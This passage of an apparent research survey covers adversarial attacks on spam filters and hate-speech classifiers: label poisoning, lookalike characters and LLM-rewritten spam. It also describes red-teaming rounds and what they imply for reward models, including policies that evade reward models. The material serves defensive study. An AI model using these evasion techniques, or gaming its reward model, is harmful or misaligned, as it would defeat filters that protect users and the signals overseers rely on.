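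The other defence moves the thresholds for blocking and delivering mail to match the new scores. This stopped the filter from marking legitimate messages as spam, but it then marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes another proposal, which is to treat common words as neutral because attackers can easily guess them. But this would leave the rare words in a 90,000-word attack unprotected.

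### False reports and disguised letters at Gmail

Attackers can also corrupt the labels directly. *Spam or ham?* uses four months of voting data from a large webmail provider to describe how spammers use bots in compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The filter then learns to treat the messages as legitimate, and the spammers can send from the same addresses for longer.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that Gmail faced the same tactic, with at least four large attempts to mislead its filter through false "not spam" reports between late November 2017 and early 2018. It recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, comparing each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring the new filter to classify a trusted set of attacks and normal messages correctly before it goes into use.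 A limit per user helps less when spammers control many accounts, so the other two checks matter more then.

Bursztein warns that attackers will also use any feedback system to get legitimate content penalised, for example by filing false reports to hurt a competitor. He advises operators to combine reports with other evidence before penalising anyone.

Other attacks change letters rather than words. Spammers insert invisible characters or replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, so a person reads the usual word but the filter receives an unfamiliar one. Retraining the filter on each new spelling would never end. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead changed how the filter encodes words.

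RETVec encodes each character in binary and passes up to 16 characters per word through a small network, which outputs 256 numbers. Training takes two versions of the same word, often with artificial typos, and pushes their outputs close together. A classifier built on these outputs can treat a misspelled word much like the original, even if it has never seen that misspelling.

When Gmail's spam classifier switched to RETVec, its detection rate rose by 38% and its false positive rate (legitimate messages marked as spam) fell by 19.4%, according to Google (2023). Google didn't publish the underlying rates or say how much of the improvement came from resistance to disguised letters. Still, the result suggests that a better representation can remove a whole family of attacks without trading one kind of error for the other. But RETVec's training does nothing specific to counter spam rewritten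 in ordinary, correctly spelled words.

### Drift and spam written by language models

Mail also changes over time, so a filter can become outdated even if nobody attacks its training data. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, define this drift as a change in the mix of messages, a change in which ones count as malicious, or both. They note that many studies of detecting phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other private information) report high accuracy without considering drift. According to Taylor and colleagues, the content and source of a phishing campaign can change every hour. Dalvi and colleagues say that ordinary methods for handling drift aren't enough, because they don't account for changes that the filter itself causes.

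One response is to retrain only when performance seems to be declining. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* describes an ensemble that detects such declines and retrains itself without manual labels. On blog data, it significantly reduced how often the classifiers needed retraining. But the ensemble could miss spam that fools every member in the same way, a weakness it shares with ensembles of reward models.

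Language models have made it easy to change a message's wording. Columbia Engineering reported in 2025 that more than half of spam emails are now written with AI, and that attackers mainly use it to fix errors and improve the writing rather than to change their strategy. Even these edits weaken filters that depend on wording. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on messages written by ChatGPT.

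Their own detector corrects spelling and splits joined words before it classifies a message. They trained it on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and tested it on later ones. It reached 94.26% accuracy, though a detector that called every message legitimate would have scored 83.3%. All the legitimate mail came from Enron and dated from 1997 to 2002, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise Enron's emails.

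In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite spam that the open-source filter SpamAssassin had caught. Rewriting cost about 0.17 cents per email. When they removed most of the headers, which record technical details such as a message's route, 73.7% of the rewritten messages got past the filter, compared with 9.4% when they kept the original headers. Replacing individual spam words with milder ones worked at most 0.4% of the time.

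The 73.7% figure exaggerates the danger to a working filter. Without the headers, SpamAssassin caught only 9% of the spam even before rewriting, and the figure comes from just 137 messages in a collection almost twenty years old. The gap between the two results still shows the value of evidence outside the text. Gmail's filters also use the sender's reputation, which a spammer can't improve by rewriting a message.

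More convincing spam may also make user reports less reliable, since people who believe a message are unlikely to report it. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, emails tailored to each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. The generic emails did equally badly whether people or language models wrote them, so the extra clicks came from the personal details.

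Language models can help defenders too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected phishing in a set of 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. A fixed set of this size can't show how well such a detector would work once attackers started testing messages against it. The same study estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, which gives attackers plenty of reason to run those tests.

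### Which failures carry over to reward models

Policies also evade reward models, and they have better information than spammers do. In their most thorough search, Lowd and Meek used about 69,000 test messages and learned only whether each one got through. The counselling policy trained by Baldo and colleagues learned from numerical scores for about 102,000 replies. Gmail can hide its spam scores and limit testing, but a developer can't hide the reward from the policy that trains on it. A spammer's message also has to sell something, while the only comparable constraint on a policy is the KL penalty.

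In other ways, the developer of a reward model has more control than someone running a spam filter. Spammers are outsiders who continue as long as spam pays, whereas the developer can stop the policy, inspect its outputs or return it to its starting point. Drift is also easier to manage because most of it comes from the policy's own training. That drift stops when training stops, and the developer can sample the new responses immediately. Users' requests and preferences will still change over the years, so a reward model can become outdated even without an adversary.

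Outsiders can poison the labels if the developer trains on open user feedback, but they have little access to pairs labelled by hired annotators. The attack by Nelson and colleagues also points to a risk that exists even without outsiders and with correct labels. An automated search might produce terrible responses that all happen to contain bullet points. Marking them as rejected is correct, but the reward model may learn to penalise bullet points in good answers too. A developer could check for this by training with and without each new batch and comparing the scores of known good responses.

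False positives are harder to notice in a reward-model loop than in email. A person who misses a message can look in the spam folder and correct the mistake. When a reward model scores a good kind of response too low, the policy gradually stops producing it, so later rounds contain few examples that could reveal the error. Developers therefore need a permanent set of good responses, including unusual ones, and should check after every round that the scores of these responses haven't fallen relative to those of worse ones.

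Reward models also forget old attacks, but this is the easiest of these failures to prevent. The automated searches described earlier produced at most a few thousand pairs, so a developer can keep all of them in the training data.

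## Adversarial data in content moderation

Platforms that host comments and posts follow much the same loop as email providers. A classifier flags posts that may break the rules, users find ways past it, and moderators label the misses and retrain it. The labels are harder to agree on than in email. Nearly everyone would call an emailed advert for fake pills spam, but people often disagree about whether a post is hateful, and the same word can be an insult from one person and a greeting from another.

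### Rounds of attack on hate-speech classifiers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of the loop at Facebook in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They began with a classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. The team collected 1,000 messages in each of three rounds and retrained on all the data after each round.

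The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. They also used less profanity, which appeared in 18.2% of the offensive messages they wrote with no classifier to beat, but in only 1.2% of those from the third adversarial round. They used more negation and figurative phrases, such as "snakes hiding in the grass". When the team let workers reply within a conversation, the average score rose to 2.89, because a reply can be offensive even if the sentence is harmless by itself.

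Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran a larger version in *Learning from the Worst*. They trained their first classifier on 11 public datasets with about 469,000 entries. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 new entries, 54% of them hateful. In the first round, annotators used their own ideas to fool the classifier. In the second, they received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and in the last two they based their entries on material from real hate sites.

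From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits of the other half, about 15,000 edits in all. Each edit was meant to change the label while altering as little text as possible, for example by replacing a group of people with "the local council". Only 18 left the label unchanged. Such pairs make it harder for a classifier to rely on single words, because most words appear under both labels.

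| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries that fooled the classifier | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Hateful entries that fooled it | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Non-hateful entries that fooled it | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| Agreement between annotators (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | not reported | 0.815 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The overall rate hardly changed between the last two rounds. Vidgen and colleagues argue that this understates the classifier's improvement, since the annotators were getting better too. But later data also helped less. On the fourth round's test set, adding the second round's data raised the classifier's score from 60.9 to 74.8 out of 100, while then adding the third round's data raised it only to 76.0.

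They also used an outside test, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). It has 3,728 short cases in 29 groups, chosen after a review of earlier research and interviews with staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Each non-hateful case differs only slightly from a hateful one. The table shows some results for Perspective, a widely used moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit.

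| Type of case | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Spaces between letters | Hateful | 74.0% |
| Digits in place of letters | Hateful | 68.2% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Quotation of hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | Not hateful | 3.8% |

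Perspective got 77% of all HateCheck cases right. Vidgen and colleagues' first classifier scored 60% and their last one 95%. This comparison favours the last classifier, because the weaknesses that annotators exploited in the second round resemble the ones HateCheck tests. Röttger and colleagues also removed cases on which their annotators disagreed, so a high score is weak evidence that a classifier handles contested posts well.

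### A production loop at OpenAI

In both of these projects, people invented the hard cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI looked for them in real traffic instead. This was difficult because harmful text is rare. In a random sample, 0.17% of texts were hateful and 0.09% concerned self-harm.

The team ran the latest classifier on a large random sample of traffic, then selected some texts for labelling at random, some for their high scores in a harmful category, and some for scores close to 0.5. The team then weighted the selected texts by the square root of how common their type was, so a type 100 times as common got only ten times the weight. In a test of three rounds with about 2,000 texts each, 40% of the selected texts were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. Classifiers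 trained on the selected texts also improved more in every category than those trained on randomly chosen ones.

Rare categories also make it hard to check the annotators. If 0.17% of texts are hateful, an annotator who marks everything as harmless is right 99.8% of the time. For each category, auditors therefore reviewed ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored as probably harmful. The team also split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used it to look for wrong labels in the other. Auditors checked a sample of the labels that the classifiers disagreed with, and if more than 30% were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed texts.

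Before each release, staff attacked the new classifier by hand. They found that a "#" raised the hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. The classifier also gave "I hate black cats!" a high score. It could flag the phrase "all immigrants" by itself, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were harmful. To find such errors automatically, the team deleted words from training examples until the score dropped, which left the words that mattered most. About 97% of these were real signs of harm. The rest included irrelevant symbols, such as full stops, and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised.

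The fix was to fill templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with a group of people in some sentences and an object, such as a black blanket, in others. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score for detecting hate in real traffic from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding another 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic helped more, raising the score to 0.843. Adding many synthetic texts without checking their labels made the classifier worse.

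### More false alarms

Hardening a classifier can make it flag more harmless text. Dinan and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary Wikipedia comments as well as on attacks. Their figures imply these counts for every 1,000 offensive comments in the test:

| Training data | Offensive comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 815 | 141 |
| With three rounds of ordinary offensive messages | 820 | 178 |
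| With three rounds of adversarial messages | 861 | 346 |

The adversarial data helped the classifier catch 46 more offensive comments but led it to flag 205 more harmless ones. Adding the same number of ordinary messages caused far fewer extra false alarms, so the increase came mainly from the kind of data, not its quantity. Workers had written only offensive messages, and the harmless examples came from friendly small talk. The classifier therefore saw many offensive messages that looked harmless but few harmless ones that looked offensive. The team also used the adversarial data to set the flagging threshold, which may explain part of the increase.

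Vidgen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their first round, 65% of the entries were hateful, and the classifier trained on them got 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases right but only 67% of the non-hateful ones, a lower share than its predecessor. The later rounds contained equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful entries, and the last classifier got 93% of the non-hateful cases right. Collecting errors in both directions seems to prevent much of the harm, although the team also changed other things between rounds.

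The proportion of harmful examples in the training data matters even if every label is correct. Suppose a classifier is trained only on data like OpenAI's selected texts, 40% of which were harmful, and it gives a text a 50% chance of being harmful. If the selection changed only the proportions, the same text in ordinary traffic would have about a 5% chance of being harmful. When harmful text is rare, even a low error rate can make most flags wrong. In 100,000 texts with 170 hateful ones, a classifier that catches 95% of the hate and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag about 160 hateful texts and 1,000 harmless ones. Developers therefore have to set the threshold on a random sample of real traffic, not on the hard cases.

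### Dialect and reclaimed words

These false alarms affect some groups more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card et al., 2019) studied classifiers trained on two popular collections of tweets. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English more typical of white users. Many tweets in that collection came from a search for words linked to hate speech, so the rates would be lower on ordinary tweets. But on a separate, much larger collection, the classifier still rated tweets in African American English as offensive about twice as often.

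The bias was in the labels, so a classifier that fit them better would have reproduced it more closely. Sap and colleagues showed that the instructions given to annotators affect the labels. Without extra information, annotators said that 42.5% of tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the instructions pointed out the dialect, this fell to 33.1%. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

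Many platforms are now replacing classifiers like Perspective, which is being retired, with language models that read the moderation policy in their prompt. A platform can then change a rule without collecting new data. *CoPE* (2025), for example, presents a small language model for this kind of labelling. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether this approach helps with reclaimed slurs. It gave eight models 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled as reclaimed or derogatory by at least five members of the targeted community.

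No model agreed reliably with the community. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and almost all the models scored below zero on the slur against Black people. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so calling every post reclaimed would be right that often. Only two models did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. When the researchers added a sentence to another model's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the model became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory posts.

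The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the community, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But a moderator often doesn't know who wrote a post either, and retraining on the text alone can't supply that information. The problem also varies by language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

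### Coded language and misuse of reports

Users can evade a classifier by changing a word's spelling or avoiding the word. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier handled altered spelling poorly. When someone wrote an insult with spaces between the letters, the classifier's prediction depended on the last two letters. A better word encoding, like the one Gmail adopted, can handle many spelling tricks.

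Classifiers can struggle to detect hostility expressed in ordinary words. In Vidgen and colleagues' data, threats fooled the classifiers only 18.2% of the time, while implicit abuse did so 46.4% of the time and praise for hateful people or events 55.4%. A community can also agree to use an everyday word, such as the name of a fruit, as a code for a group of people. If moderators label these posts correctly and retrain the classifier, it may start to flag people who are discussing fruit. Spam filters had the same problem with innocent words, but in moderation users can change the code as soon as they notice it no longer works.

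Reports from users create another weakness. False reports can get legitimate posts removed, as Bursztein warned in his advice to operators, and an organised group can file many of them. Even accurate reports can bias a classifier if they are selective. Suppose two communities each write 10,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules. A hostile group targets the first community, so 80 of its violations are reported, compared with only 10 of the second's. Moderators judge all 90 correctly. If the training process treats unreported posts as acceptable, the first community will seem eight times as likely to break the rules, and the classifier may learn to treat its vocabulary as a warning sign. Labelling a random sample of posts, as OpenAI did, would show that the two communities break the rules at similar rates.

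### Whose judgement the classifier predicts

Disagreement matters more in content moderation than in email filtering because a platform that removes a post removes it for everyone, while an email provider can filter each person's mail differently. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement on 85% of the comments in its dataset. That figure includes disagreement on several questions, including whether raters would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform, so it doesn't mean that raters were evenly split on most comments.

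Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured how much disagreement reduces a classifier's real accuracy. They first had to separate differences of opinion from careless answers. Their dataset of online comments included about 100,000 cases in which the same person had rated a comment more than once. If a person gives an answer other than their usual one with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability

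r = 2p(1 − p)

For comments on which 55–60% of raters agreed, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 0.18. If six of ten raters call such a comment toxic, the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic" is then

(0.6 − p) / (1 − 2p) ≈ 65%

So careless answers made opinion look more evenly divided than it was, but 35% of people would still disagree with the majority.

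They then tested a popular type of toxicity classifier. Its AUROC was 0.973 when measured against majority labels, which means a toxic comment almost always scored higher than a harmless one. Measured against the usual answers of individual raters, it was 0.726. A perfect predictor of the majority label would have reached only 0.734, or 0.806 with another way of estimating p. The classifier was already close to the first limit, so more hard cases with majority labels could have improved it very little. The same correction barely affected tasks with clearer answers. A perfect predictor of the majority would still satisfy 99.7% of raters on the meaning of a word in a sentence and 91.1% on the subject of a photo.

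Several of the same researchers proposed a different approach in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). Their model predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, using the text, the annotator's identity and the groups they belong to. A moderator chooses the make-up of a 12-person jury, and the system selects annotators who fit it and combines their predicted ratings.

For example, suppose a platform removes comments with an average toxicity rating above 1, and members of one group would rate a comment 0.6 on average while members of another would rate it 1.9. A jury with nine members of the first group and three of the second averages 0.93, so the comment stays. Replacing one member of the first group with one of the second raises the average to 1.03, and the platform removes the comment. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses the decision,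 which shows how much the decision depends on who is judging.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier's error was largest for Black annotators, at 1.12, and the new model reduced it to 0.65. With information about groups alone, the average error was 0.81, so much of the improvement came from treating annotators as individuals.

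Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 juries in the analysis had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators, and using them changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. This doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because there was no agreed standard to compare them with. Someone still has to choose the jurors, though the method makes that choice visible.

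### Over-blocking and contested labels in reward models

Some false alarms in moderation have no equivalent in reward models. A classifier that becomes stricter about everything removes more posts, but a uniform drop in a reward model's scores doesn't change its rankings. The rankings get worse when good responses lose points for a feature they share with the attacks, as legitimate mail did when spammers used its words. For instance, a history answer that quotes propaganda to refute it could score below a vague answer that quotes nothing.

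Dialect bias already appears in reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and mainstream English. The models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts and frequently scored them lower than the mainstream versions. If an adversarial search uses these scores to decide which responses are bad, retraining could strengthen the bias.

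Developers could limit this damage with small edits like those Vidgen and colleagues used. For every attack that a developer adds as a rejected response, someone can write a good response that keeps most of the attack's wording, and pair it as the preferred response with a worse one. The reward model then can't lower its loss just by penalising the shared words. Developers could also group their permanent test set of good responses by feature, as HateCheck does with its cases, to see which kinds the model has started to underrate after each round.

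Contested labels are harder to deal with, and the search tends to produce more of them. Agreement in Vidgen and colleagues' project fell from 0.815 to 0.52 as annotators moved from obvious abuse to subtler material. A developer who collects the same number of votes per pair in every round will therefore get less reliable labels in later rounds. Jury learning can help the developer decide which pairs need extra votes, if the developer records who gave each label and has enough labels from each person. If replacing one or two jurors would reverse the preferred response, the preference depends on which group of raters the developer follows, and the developer shouldn't train on the pair as a correction of the reward model's mistake.
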